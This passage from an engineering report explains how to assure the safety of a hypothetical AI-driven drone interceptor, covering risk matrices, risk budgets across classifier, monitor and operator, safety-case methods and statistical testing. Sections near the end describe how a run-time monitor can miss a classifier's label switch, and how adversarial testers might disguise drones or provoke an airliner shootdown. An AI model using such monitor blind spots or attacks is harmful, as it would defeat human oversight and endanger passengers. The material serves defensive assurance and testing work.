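Neither method covers which hazards matter most or who must accept them. American projects decide this using the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. Edition E is still current, and the Department of the Air Force cited it in May 2026 in a safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026). A 2023 amendment, Change 1, added the prevention of civilian harm, as Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The plan behind the amendment called for features such as the ability to abort a weapon after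 launch, which would suit the interceptor. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that an edition F would follow if officials approved it.

Engineers give each hazard a severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and a probability, from improbable to frequent. A matrix combines the two into a risk level of low, medium, serious or high. Any hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic, so a crash that could kill one glider pilot gets the same severity as one that could kill everyone on a full airliner. A catastrophic hazard is at least a medium risk unless the project eliminates it.

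The probability depends on what the team counts. Suppose the invented interceptor wrongly engages one crewed aircraft in 100 years. With 20,000 aircraft tracks a year, that is one in 2 million tracks, or 5 in 10 million. An appendix to the standard gives example bands for the probability levels, which lead to very different rankings:

| Exposure counted | Expected wrongful engagements | Probability level | Risk |
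|---|---|---|---|
| One crewed aircraft track | 5 in 10 million | Improbable | Medium |
| One base for a year | 1 in 100 | Probable | High |
| 50 such bases for a year | 1 in 2 | Frequent | High |

The choice of unit matters because a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk, but not a medium one. The Department of Defense requires projects to record their numerical definitions, so an assessor can at least see which unit they chose. A yearly rate, given for one base and for the whole fleet, gives officials a better idea of the danger. Engineers can still use the rate per track for design.

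For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with a measure of how much control the software has, on the grounds that estimating how often a software function will fail is "difficult at best". It defines five software control categories. In the first, "autonomous", software controls hazardous hardware and nothing can safely intervene in time. In the second, "semi-autonomous", independent safeguards have time to act. Directive 3000.09 defines both terms differently. The invented interceptor is autonomous under the directive, but its recogniser would be semi-autonomous under the standard if the monitor and operator have time to stop a launch.

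The control category and severity determine the level of rigour, which is the amount of analysis and testing required. For a catastrophic hazard, both control categories lead to the highest level, at which engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. A team that skips any of this must record a high risk.

This works poorly for a learned component. The highest level adds only code analysis to the level below it, and code analysis reveals little about how a neural network will behave. A team could complete every task and still not know how often the network mistakes helicopters for drones. The sensible remedy is to apply the same rigour to the training data, labels and training process, since these determine what the network does.

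### Remove what can be removed, then set a tolerable rate

Under MIL-STD-882E, a team should first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then add warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. For a catastrophic hazard, it should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An interceptor that cannot climb to the height airliners fly at does not endanger them, however badly its recogniser performs. It would still endanger low-flying helicopters, and the team has to decide how much of that danger is tolerable.

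Teams take such targets from laws, accident records, established practice and official judgement. In Britain, the MOD's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024) sets two conditions. The team must reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting any further safeguard unless the sacrifice, which can include money, time and operational effects, is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The remaining risk must also be tolerable to wider society, not only to the people directly affected. For example, soldiers may accept some danger from an interceptor that protects them, but passengers on a passing airliner have not agreed to that danger.

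The invented project tolerates at most one wrongful engagement in 100 years. Under the British policy, meeting that limit would not be enough if a cheap second camera could halve the risk. The limit also looks less strict when measured in lives. If every wrongful engagement destroyed an airliner carrying 150 people, it would allow an average of 1.5 deaths a year around a single base. An official might accept one wrongful engagement in 100 years for light aircraft but demand a much lower rate for airliners.

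Another possible target is for the machine to be "as good as a human". Engineers would have to decide whether they mean a rested expert in an exercise or a frightened novice under attack, and they would need to know how often that person makes mistakes. Based on the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average number of shootdowns in a war of that kind is 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. The two shootdowns also do not measure human judgement alone, because the crews relied on an automated system.

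The comparison would also have to hold the number of missed drones constant, because a crew that seldom fires will seldom hit the wrong aircraft. Even if crews and the machine had the same average error rates, the risks could differ, because two crews may make different mistakes, while every copy of a network has the same weakness, which an enemy can exploit at every base. Human performance is still worth measuring, by giving crews and the machine the same simulated attacks. If the machine does worse than the crews, that is a strong reason to reject it, but it may do better and still be too dangerous for the airliners.

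### Divide the rate among the safeguards

The invented project has three safeguards against firing on a crewed aircraft: the learned classifier, a run-time monitor and the operator. It allows the classifier to mistake 1 crewed aircraft in 1,000 for a drone, the monitor to miss 1 such mistake in 100, and the operator to fail to veto 1 wrongful engagement in 20:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000 = 5 in 10 million per track

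With 20,000 tracks a year, the classifier would make 20 dangerous mistakes a year. The monitor would reduce these to one every five years, and the operator would reduce them further to one every 100 years. If the attack is too fast for the operator to intervene, the rate returns to one every five years unless the other safeguards become 20 times better.

Multiplying the three figures assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so that a misclassified aircraft is no more likely than any other to get past the monitor or the operator. Fog could easily make them fail together. The team also chooses how to divide the overall requirement among the safeguards. Halving the classifier's error rate and doubling the monitor's miss rate would give the same product. The team should set the strictest requirements for the safeguards it can most easily improve and test. Testing the classifier against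 its own requirement is far easier than testing the rate for the whole system, which would take millions of tracks.

Critics say such budgets make guesses look precise. Nobody knows that an operator will fail exactly 1 time in 20 during an attack, and an enemy can change the classifier's error rate overnight. The critics are right that this limits what the result can prove. If each of the three figures were three times worse than planned, the interceptor would wrongly engage an aircraft about once in four years instead of once in 100.

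But that calculation is possible only because the team wrote the figures down. A requirement without numbers still relies on guesses, but readers can't see them. A fictional specification in Pereira and colleagues' paper requires the system to make an accidental launch "improbable", without stating over what period or number of operations. Teams can instead follow guidance in MIL-STD-882E and count the independent safeguards that remain after a software error. The risk is medium if two remain and serious if only one does. This avoids guessing at probabilities, but it counts a monitor that misses half of all mistakes the same as one that misses 1 in 100.

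Numerical targets are therefore worth setting, as long as the team treats them as limits to design and test against, not as forecasts. The team should give a range for each figure and show officials which figure affects the result most. The standard's doubts about software probabilities also apply less to a classifier, because it makes mistakes often enough for the team to measure their rate, at least under the conditions tested.

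### Write requirements that a tester can check

The accuracy requirement for the invented interceptor's classifier should apply to whole tracks rather than single pictures: within the operational design domain, the classifier shall label no more than 1 crewed aircraft track in 1,000 as a drone at any point when the system could fire. "The classifier shall be 99.9 per cent accurate" would be a poor requirement because it combines two kinds of mistake, firing on aircraft and missing drones, and does not specify what counts as one trial. A camera may take 200 pictures of an aircraft as it passes. If a single wrong label could trigger a launch, and the errors were independent, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per picture would endanger 18 per cent of aircraft.

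Even this could hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 2 per cent of the tracks are microlights, or 400 a year, and the classifier mistakes 1 in 20 of them for drones but makes no other mistakes. It would make 20 mistakes in 20,000 tracks and pass, though microlight pilots would bear the whole risk. As well as limiting the average, the team should set a limit for each type of aircraft and for difficult conditions such as dusk.

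The classifier also needs a minimum detection rate for drones, because otherwise a version that never detects one would pass. It needs a time limit so that the monitor and operator can act before launch. The requirements should also cover what the system does with unfamiliar objects and conditions outside the domain, where no measured error rate applies.

Engineers should record, with each requirement, the hazard it addresses and the share of the budget it uses. If the base later opens to civilian flights and traffic doubles to 40,000 tracks a year, they can see at once that the same classifier, monitor and operator would allow one wrongful engagement in 50 years, and that something has to improve.

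## Write the safety case

Once a project has numerical requirements, its team has to convince officials that the system meets them, and test reports alone are not enough. If a report states that a classifier mislabelled 1 aircraft in 1,000, officials still do not know whether the tests included gliders, whether the weapon uses the same weights that were tested, or whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough. In a safety case, the team answers such questions and sets out its reasoning so that others can check it for mistakes.

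### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the classifier labels no more than 1 crewed aircraft track in 1,000 as a drone". Evidence is a record that helps establish the claim, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For the classifier claim, it would have to include reasons to believe that the test tracks resemble those of the aircraft that pass the base, and that the weapon contains the weights the team tested.

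A case also states its context (the place, use and version of the system it covers) and its assumptions (claims the team relies on without supporting them). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the arguments are valid only in the stated context. If an army moves an interceptor from a desert base to one beside a civil airport, the old case no longer applies, even though the weapon has not changed.

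Engineers commonly use one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), they draw claims as "goals", reasoning as "strategies" and evidence as "solutions", with separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Another symbol marks a claim that still needs support, so a reviewer can quickly find the unfinished branches.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has fewer symbols. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, restrict it to five kinds of step. An engineer may split a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, calculate or prove a result, or attach evidence. The engineer must justify each step with a "side claim". For example, a team that tested a network on a large computer may apply the results to the copy in the weapon only if it adds a side claim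 that the two copies give the same outputs.

Engineers can express the same argument in either notation. GSN shows the context more clearly, while side claims make it harder to skip a step in the reasoning. A diagram is only part of the case, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect the reasoning to appear in prose as well.

The team must also choose what kind of argument to make. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds, including risk-based and comparative arguments. A risk-based case for the hypothetical base-defence interceptor would claim that it keeps within a limit on wrongful engagements. A comparative case would claim that it is no more dangerous than the guns and crews it replaces. The comparative case is attractive when nobody can agree on a limit, but Lee and colleagues warn that the older system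 may never have been formally certified.

### Build the case for the learned component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for writing a learned component's safety case while building the component. At the end of each of its six stages, the team fills in a GSN argument template.

| Stage | What the team produces | Claim that this supports |
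|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Descriptions of the component, system and environment; the component's safety requirements | The component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment |
| Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them | The model's requirements capture the component's safety requirements, and the model meets them |
| Data | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log of how the team made them | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
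| Training | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way, and it passes the internal tests |
| Verification | Results from independent tests and, where feasible, proofs | The model meets each requirement on inputs that its developers did not use |
| Deployment | A log of assumptions; a check of the hardware; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system |

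Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. During scoping, engineers decide how many missed signs are tolerable, then work out what the car needs from each video frame and state those requirements without mentioning a neural network. The detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

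The scoping argument includes the assumption that the engineers who analysed the whole car gave the detector the right requirements. The same assumption would apply to the interceptor. If its hazard analysis overlooked powered paragliders, a team could follow all six stages correctly and still produce a classifier that mistakes paragliders for drones.

In the requirements stage, the team translates the three figures into a quantity developers can measure. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. The detector must reach it across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, sign obstruction and sign damage.

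Translating a requirement into this score can go wrong. A detector that found 90 per cent of signs and never raised a false alarm could score 0.90, yet it would fall short of the required 95 per cent. AMLAS guards against this by requiring the team to show that the new requirement satisfies the original ones. A weapon project would do better to keep its separate limits for firing on aircraft and for missing drones.

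The data stage covers four properties. Relevant data resemble the inputs the component will receive in use, and complete data cover the required conditions. Accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data contain enough examples of each class. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist in Britain. It also adds synthetic pictures of heavy rain because it has too few real ones. The listed conditions make 1,728 combinations, and the team needs examples of every combination that can occur.

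Training produces many candidate models, and several may meet every requirement. Some of these may miss fewer signs while others raise fewer false alarms, so the team has to choose a trade-off and record its reasons. For the interceptor, that choice would shift risk between people in passing aircraft and people on the base. The officials who accept the risk should therefore see the choice rather than leave it to the developers.

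For verification, people independent of the developers test the model on deliberately difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. These tests are good for finding weaknesses, but their error rate does not predict the rate in service. A classifier that fails on 1 in 100 difficult aircraft tracks may still meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 for ordinary traffic. The interceptor's team would need a second, representative set of tracks to measure the error rate for ordinary traffic.

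In the deployment stage, the team checks whether the real hardware and software match what the developers assumed. The car's small computer stores weights with fewer digits, so the team repeats the verification tests on it. The team must also keep monitoring the component in use. When a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into use, its team discovered that the system could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The design analysis had missed this hazard, so the team had to revisit the hazard analysis.

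Other teams have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, wildfire alerts and advice on treating sepsis. These projects are good evidence that engineers can follow the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it and list basic open questions, including how to define precise measures for safety requirements.

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, which was used to train Centaur. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and for having few software tools. For a weapon whose weights stay fixed between releases, the focus on development matters less than the shortage of tools, because a team that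 retrains its network four times a year will have to revise much of the case by hand each time.

Defence suppliers have begun to use the method. In April 2026, Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales UK, presented an evaluation that aligns the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. The assurance requirements become stricter as people move from approving the machine's actions to supervising them. This makes sense because a person who approves every action is a safeguard, and once that person only supervises, the machine has to prevent more of the errors itself. The framework also includes health monitoring, fault tolerance and watchdogs, which detect when software has stopped working properly.

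### Extend the case to the whole system

AMLAS covers one component, so the project still needs a safety case for the system around it. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, has sponsored work on this for years. Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, examined which safety arguments engineers can and cannot make about such systems. Adelard then wrote templates for Dstl, using CAE.

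The top claim in the Adelard templates is that the system is "acceptably safe", meaning it meets its safety requirements well enough for the responsible officials to sign it off under British defence policy. The team supports this claim by arguing that the requirements cover all the necessary safe behaviour, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them. British defence projects often divide their safety cases into these three parts.

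In the template for hazard analysis, the team first argues that it used suitable risk criteria, methods and people. It then argues that the analysis found all the relevant accidents, their credible causes and the possible safeguards. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that completeness is hard to demonstrate, and suggest evidence such as simulation results, incident reports and minutes of review meetings. Minutes are weak evidence by themselves, because they can show that experts met without showing that they considered unusual hazards, such as a paraglider.

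The template for a safety monitor covers a learned sensor, the guards that watch it and the actions that restore safety. One guard checks whether conditions are unfamiliar, another whether the network is unstable, and a third whether its behaviour stays within set limits. The team must show that each part works and, in a side claim, that the parts together keep the system safe. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards so that engineers can check them by conventional methods.

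They also explain how such a monitor can fail. If a small change in the image makes the network switch between two outputs that are both within the permitted limits, the monitor may not detect the switch. For example, it may miss an interceptor's classifier switching from "helicopter" to "drone", because both are valid labels. Adding sensors helps only if they fail independently. Five independent sensors that are each right 90 per cent of the time give a correct majority about 99 per cent of the time, but if their classifiers were all trained without examples of paragliders, they may all misclassify one.

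Evidence for the learned component comes from how the team developed it and how it performed in real and simulated trials. The hardest step is to justify combining the two kinds of evidence, because developers and safety engineers measure different things. A high score on a public image dataset may show that a network is well made and fast enough, but it is little evidence of how accurate the network will be over a particular base.

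The template for later changes requires the team to argue that it has chosen the right changes, can install them correctly and has an organisation able to manage them. If the team updates one base at a time, the case has to cover the old and new versions.

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates with an unarmed transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind, and excluded autonomous war fighting. They assumed "limited tension between operational needs and safety". That assumption doesn't hold for an interceptor, because stopping it leaves the base exposed. A weapons project can reuse the templates' structure but needs a new argument for what counts as a safe response.

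### British arguments and American tasks

British defence projects usually set out their reasoning in an explicit safety case. American projects more often complete a prescribed set of analyses and tests, then rate the remaining hazards on a risk matrix. In both countries an official decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the American official may have to assemble the argument from separate reports.

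In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose that the US Department of Defense also adopt explicit arguments. Several of them work in the department's AI office. They object that specialists in safety, cybersecurity, law and performance review a system separately and use different vocabularies. For example, security testers may check a robot for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without noticing that an enemy could make it move dangerously by showing its camera a misleading pattern.

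Under their framework, the top claim is that the system, when used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The team first defines its claims, the evidence it needs, and who will review and accept the case. It then tests and improves the system until the relevant people accept the top claim. Once the system is fielded, the team maintains that acceptance by monitoring the system and reassessing it after major changes. Teams can reuse evidence from existing reviews, which should save them from repeating tests for different offices.

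The top claim is broader than the British one because it includes mission success. That suits a weapon, which has to be effective as well as safe. But Kapusta and colleagues set no acceptable level of risk and prescribe no test methods, and they concede that projects need more detail before they can apply the framework.

Prescribed tasks are easier to compare between projects and harder to skip, but finishing them may reveal little about a learned component, as with the tasks in MIL-STD-882E. A safety case requires the team to explain why its evidence is enough, but the team also chooses that evidence and may present it persuasively. For learned components, it is probably best to require both certain tests and a safety case that explains what the results mean. Countries differ on this out of habit rather than principle. Bloomfield and colleagues cite American work for NASA and the civil aviation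 regulator that also relies on structured arguments.

### When the machine does part of the operator's job

The British approach depends on knowing who is responsible for each claim. In the Royal Navy, equipment authorities write safety cases to show that ships and weapons are "safe to operate". Training authorities and commanding officers make sure people "operate safely". Road safety is divided in a similar way, with inspections for cars and licences for drivers. Officials called duty holders accept the remaining risk, and a greater risk to life requires a more senior duty holder.

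The division becomes unclear when a machine takes over some of the operator's judgement. The navy can train and examine a sailor who identifies aircraft. If a neural network identifies them, someone has to judge its training data, which is not a job for people who train sailors or those who certify conventional equipment. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues therefore propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", to supplement the other two.

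In a safety case for the hypothetical interceptor, the launcher and a conventional monitor would come under "safe to operate", the operator's veto under "operate safely", and the classifier under the new category. Someone must also take responsibility for the claim that all of these work together, since three organisations could each approve their own part without any of them being responsible for that claim.

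Spayne and colleagues would give an autonomous system interim accreditation first, and full accreditation after a long record of safe use. An interceptor fires too rarely to build that record quickly, but the project could run its classifier on all passing aircraft with the launcher disconnected. The 20 or so dangerous mistakes expected each year would be enough to start learning from, and would put nobody in danger.

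The lowest layer of the proposal's assurance model is less practical. It calls for engineers to identify and assure every computation where reasonably practicable. That would achieve little for a neural network, because checking a single multiplication does not help anyone judge whether the network recognises helicopters. The researchers' suggestion that project teams first ask whether they need autonomy is more useful. Most of the 20 people they interviewed from the defence ministry and industry confused autonomous systems with automated ones, so some projects may be paying for autonomy they do not need. The conclusions are preliminary, and the researchers were still testing the model through interviews when they presented it in 2024.

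### A short safety argument for the interceptor

The invented project could argue as follows that its interceptor is acceptably safe for crewed aircraft:

| Part of the argument | What the project states | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The interceptor wrongly engages no more than one crewed aircraft in 100 years on average, and the risk is as low as reasonably practicable | All the claims below |
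| Context | One base with 20,000 crewed aircraft tracks a year; a stated operational design domain; one version of the weights; an operator on duty | Traffic and configuration records |
| Hazards | The analysis found the important ways in which the interceptor could engage a crewed aircraft | Records of the analysis; independent review |
| Classifier | It labels no more than 1 crewed aircraft track in 1,000 as a drone | AMLAS case, including independent tests on representative tracks |
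| Monitor | It misses no more than 1 in 100 of the classifier's mistakes | Trials using mistakes that the classifier has made |
| Operator | The operator fails to veto no more than 1 in 20 of the wrongful engagements that remain | Simulated attacks with trained crews |
| **Combination (weakest step)** | **Together, the safeguards allow no more than 5 wrongful engagements in 10 million tracks** | **Multiplication of the three rates, with reasons to believe that it is valid** |
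| Further safeguards | Any other safeguard would involve a grossly disproportionate sacrifice | A list of rejected safeguards, with their costs and benefits |

The project would need a matching argument that the interceptor stops enough drones.

The combination is the weakest step because the team cannot easily measure all three rates under the right conditions. The multiplication is valid if the team measures each safeguard on the cases that the earlier ones failed to stop:

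P(wrongful engagement) = P(classifier errs) × P(monitor misses it, given that the classifier erred) × P(operator fails, given that both failed)

The team can measure the first two rates with enough test tracks, but the third is much harder to measure. Five years of traffic, or 100,000 tracks, would produce about 100 classifier mistakes, and the monitor would miss only about one of them. One case is far too few to estimate how often operators fail. The team will therefore be tempted to test operators on all the classifier's mistakes and assume that they do equally well on the ones the monitor missed.

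That assumption could be badly wrong. Suppose operators miss 5 of the classifier's 100 mistakes, which matches the required rate of 1 in 20. If one of those five is the mistake that the monitor missed, perhaps because fog hid the aircraft from both, the interceptor will fire on it. Every safeguard would have passed its own test, but if that pattern continued, the interceptor would wrongly engage an aircraft once every five years instead of once every 100.

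The team can strengthen this step by giving the operator information that the classifier and monitor do not use, such as radio contact with pilots. It can also test crews on simulated cases that defeat both the classifier and the monitor. If it can do neither, it should give the operator no credit in the calculation. The project would then have to improve the monitor, restrict where the interceptor can fly, or ask the duty holder to accept a much higher risk.

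## Test the learned component and work out what the results show

The classifier's error rate is the easiest to test of the three rates in the invented interceptor's risk budget. A team can run recorded tracks through the network on an ordinary computer, without a weapon or a crew, and count the mistakes. It is harder to estimate from that count how often the network will misclassify aircraft that are not in the recordings.

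Testers of conventional weapons measure performance at chosen points and infer performance between them. A gun that is accurate at two and four kilometres is probably accurate at three. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that this inference can fail for machine learning. A small change in the input may change the output sharply, and failures may be scattered among ordinary conditions instead of at the extremes. The guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, so testers have to rely on samples.

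The guidebook advises government test teams and covers reinforcement learning only briefly. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) announced plans for a second edition with more on reinforcement learning, which matters for agents such as Centaur.

### Keep the test data independent

Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, and the Department of Defense suggests reserving part of it for outside testers. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a team that splits its frames at random will test the network on near-copies of its training pictures. It should instead keep all the frames from each flight, and preferably from each day and site, in either the training set or the test set.

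In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a network to find drones in ordinary video. Its mean average precision, the combined measure from the stop-sign example, was 0.698 on new clips from the training videos but 0.567 on separate videos, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the drop may reflect other differences between the videos, but reporting only the first figure would have made the network look much better than it was.

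Test data also lose their independence with use. A classifier that only just exceeds its permitted error rate will pass by luck about 1 time in 20 when tested at 95 per cent confidence. If developers produce ten such versions and give each a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. If they also study the failures and train on similar tracks, later results on the same data are even weaker evidence. The team should therefore keep a sealed set for the final test and record every attempt, including failed ones. A project that plans four releases a year will need a steady supply of new sealed data.

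The labels need to be more accurate than the classifier. If 1 in 500 tracks labelled "crewed aircraft" is really a drone, a perfect classifier will appear to make six dangerous mistakes in 3,000 such tracks. A second person looking at the same blurred picture may repeat the first person's error, so transponder signals or flight records are a better check on the labels.

### Work out how many tracks the test needs

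Suppose the classifier's true error rate is p. The chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent tracks is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it makes none, testers can exclude an error rate of p at 95 per cent confidence once that chance is no more than 1 in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

In the invented project, the classifier is allowed to mistake at most 1 in 1,000 crewed aircraft for a drone. Showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is below this limit takes 2,995 crewed-aircraft tracks without a mistake, or about eight weeks of traffic at the base. Dividing three by the maximum error rate gives approximately the number of tracks needed.

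A test that allows no mistakes can also fail a good classifier. One with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still make at least one mistake in 2,995 tracks about a quarter of the time. If the team instead runs 10,000 tracks and accepts up to four mistakes, this classifier will pass more than 99 per cent of the time, and the test will protect at least as well against a bad one. The team must choose the number of tracks and the pass mark in advance, because testers who can stop whenever the results look good are more likely to pass a bad classifier.

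By the same calculation, testing against the whole budget of 5 wrongful engagements in 10 million tracks would take about six million tracks, or 300 years of traffic at one base. Fifty bases could collect the tracks in six years, but by then a project with four releases a year would have replaced the network more than 20 times. A successful test of the classifier alone falls far short of supporting the claim for the whole system, because it rules out only error rates at least 2,000 times higher than the budget.

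### Allow for tracks that resemble one another

These numbers are valid only if each track is an independent trial, and tracks from test flights rarely are. Suppose the team collects 3,000 tracks from 100 sorties, with one aircraft passing the sensor 30 times in each. The aircraft, light and weather are the same for all 30 passes, so if the classifier gets one right, it will probably get the others right too.

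Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if tracks within a sortie are unrelated and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. For n tracks in sorties of m, the number of independent tracks they are worth is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 441. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes in the test, the team can rule out only error rates above about 0.7 per cent, seven times the limit.

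Longer sorties hardly help, because at this correlation one sortie never provides more evidence than five independent tracks, however many passes the aircraft makes. The team would need about 680 sorties of 30 tracks to support its claim, so it would do better to fly fewer passes each day, over more days and with more types of aircraft.

The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures. It is also harder to use if the classifier makes no mistakes, because the results then contain no direct evidence of how mistakes cluster. In that case, the team has to estimate the correlation from something else, such as how much the classifier's scores vary within and between sorties.

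### Report results for each condition

The invented project sets separate limits for each type of aircraft and for difficult conditions, so each limit needs its own evidence. The operational design domain has 360 combinations of aircraft, weather, lighting and background. If the team spread 2,995 tracks evenly, each combination would get about eight, and eight tracks without a mistake rule out only error rates above 31 per cent. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 for every combination would take more than a million tracks.

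A workable compromise is to test each of the six aircraft types to the full standard, which takes about 18,000 tracks, and to sample combinations of conditions more thinly. Thirty well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of conditions, such as a glider in snow, or fog at dusk. Testing these combinations can reveal failures caused by two conditions together but may miss those that require three. The Department of Defense cautions that standard test designs tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

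An experiment at the German Aerospace Center shows how much conditions can matter. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained a common type of detector on thermal video of drones and tested it on separate recordings from the same collection:

| Background | Drones missed | Detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 12% | 1% |
| Sky | 22% | 3% |
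| Mountains | 51% | 2% |
| Jungle | 58% | 1% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2% |
| All recordings | 54% | 3% |

The overall figure would mislead almost anyone who relied on it. A coastal base would expect too many misses, and a base in a town would expect too few. The false detections matter even more for a weapon, because in some of them the detector misclassified aircraft as drones. In one picture, it marked an aircraft as a drone and missed the real drone.

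Changing the camera also reduced accuracy. Two thermal cameras filmed the same flights. A detector trained and tested on the second camera's pictures scored 0.690, while one trained on the first camera's pictures scored only 0.459 on the same test. In the opposite direction, the score fell only from 0.625 to 0.614. The cameras also had different viewpoints, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a project that replaces its camera should repeat its tests, even if an earlier replacement did not reduce accuracy.

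New conditions do not always make results worse. On one of the other collections, the detector trained on the large, varied set did better than a detector trained on that collection's own pictures. Across the experiment, the choice of training data affected the score far more than the choice of network did.

These detectors judged single frames, and the researchers trained them only to find drones, treating aircraft as part of the background. An interceptor that follows a track with radar and several cameras should do better, so its builders should not use these error rates as estimates for it. The 70,214 test frames also provide limited evidence because they come from only 60 recordings, an average of ten recordings per background. If frames within a recording had a correlation of 0.2, the full set would provide about as much information as 300 independent frames.

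### Check what the confidence scores mean

The hypothetical interceptor may fire only if the classifier's score for "drone" exceeds a threshold. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the label is right, so of 1,000 tracks that score about 0.9, about 900 should be drones. To check this, testers sort tracks into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of its tracks that are drones. If the scores are too high, developers can rescale them using data they kept out of training.

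Calibration holds only for the mix of tracks in the test. Suppose the classifier recognises 95 per cent of drones and mistakes 1 crewed aircraft in 1,000 for a drone. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 99.9 per cent of its "drone" labels will be right. But if 20,000 crewed aircraft and 20 drones pass the base in a year, it will label 19 drones and 20 crewed aircraft as drones, so more than half of its "drone" labels will be wrong even though its error rates have not changed.

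During a mass attack the mixture changes again, and almost every "drone" label may be right. The team should therefore measure the two error rates separately at each possible firing threshold and use them to choose one. It should not treat a score of 0.99 as a 99 per cent probability that the target is a drone. Operators also need to know this, especially if they trained on exercises with many drones and then spend months watching airliners.

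### Disturb the inputs on purpose

In a robustness test, testers alter an input and see whether the output changes. Some alterations imitate natural conditions. Levy Birkental and colleagues added artificial fog at ten densities to the same test videos, so that only the fog varied. The drone detector's score fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.373 in the lightest fog and 0.022 in the densest. By the third level of fog, the share of drones it found had dropped from 92 to 38 per cent.

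Most of the loss therefore came in light and moderate fog. A test with only clear and very foggy pictures would have shown that fog was a problem, but not that the detector became unreliable so early. The team needs to know this to choose a minimum visibility for the operational design domain. Training on foggy pictures greatly improved the score in moderate fog but lowered it by 0.052 in clear air, and the score still fell to 0.093 in the densest fog.

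Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) found much milder effects in *Beyond Clear Skies*, which used a game engine to render the same scenes and drone flights in clear and bad weather. Fog raised the share of missed drones by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and snow by 15.8. The two studies used different detectors, training data and fog. In the first study, the fog was thickest at the centre of the picture, where camera operators had kept the drones. When Levy Birkental and colleagues spread it evenly, the lightest fog did less than half as much damage. The interceptor's builders can't predict from either study how their classifier will do in real fog, so they need at least some real foggy footage to find out which simulation is closer.

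Testers can run another robustness test on unlabelled recordings. If they mirror a picture or brighten it slightly, the classifier should still give it the same label. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs change or stay the same as they should when inputs change. The test takes little enough effort to run on every recording the project owns, but it cannot detect a classifier that is consistently wrong.

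Deliberate attacks require a different kind of test, because a classifier may withstand thousands of random changes and still fail against a single change designed by an expert. The Department of Defense expects testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods, and recommends using teams that deliberately look for failures.

A report that such a team found no successful attack means little without details of the attempt. Officials should ask how long the attackers had, whether they could examine the network's weights, and whether they used real objects at realistic distances or only edited pictures. The tests should also cover attempts to disguise a drone as an aircraft so that it gets through, and attempts to make the base shoot down an airliner. A successful attack on a single picture may do no harm if the system needs several consistent pictures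 before it can fire, so testers should repeat the attack on whole tracks.

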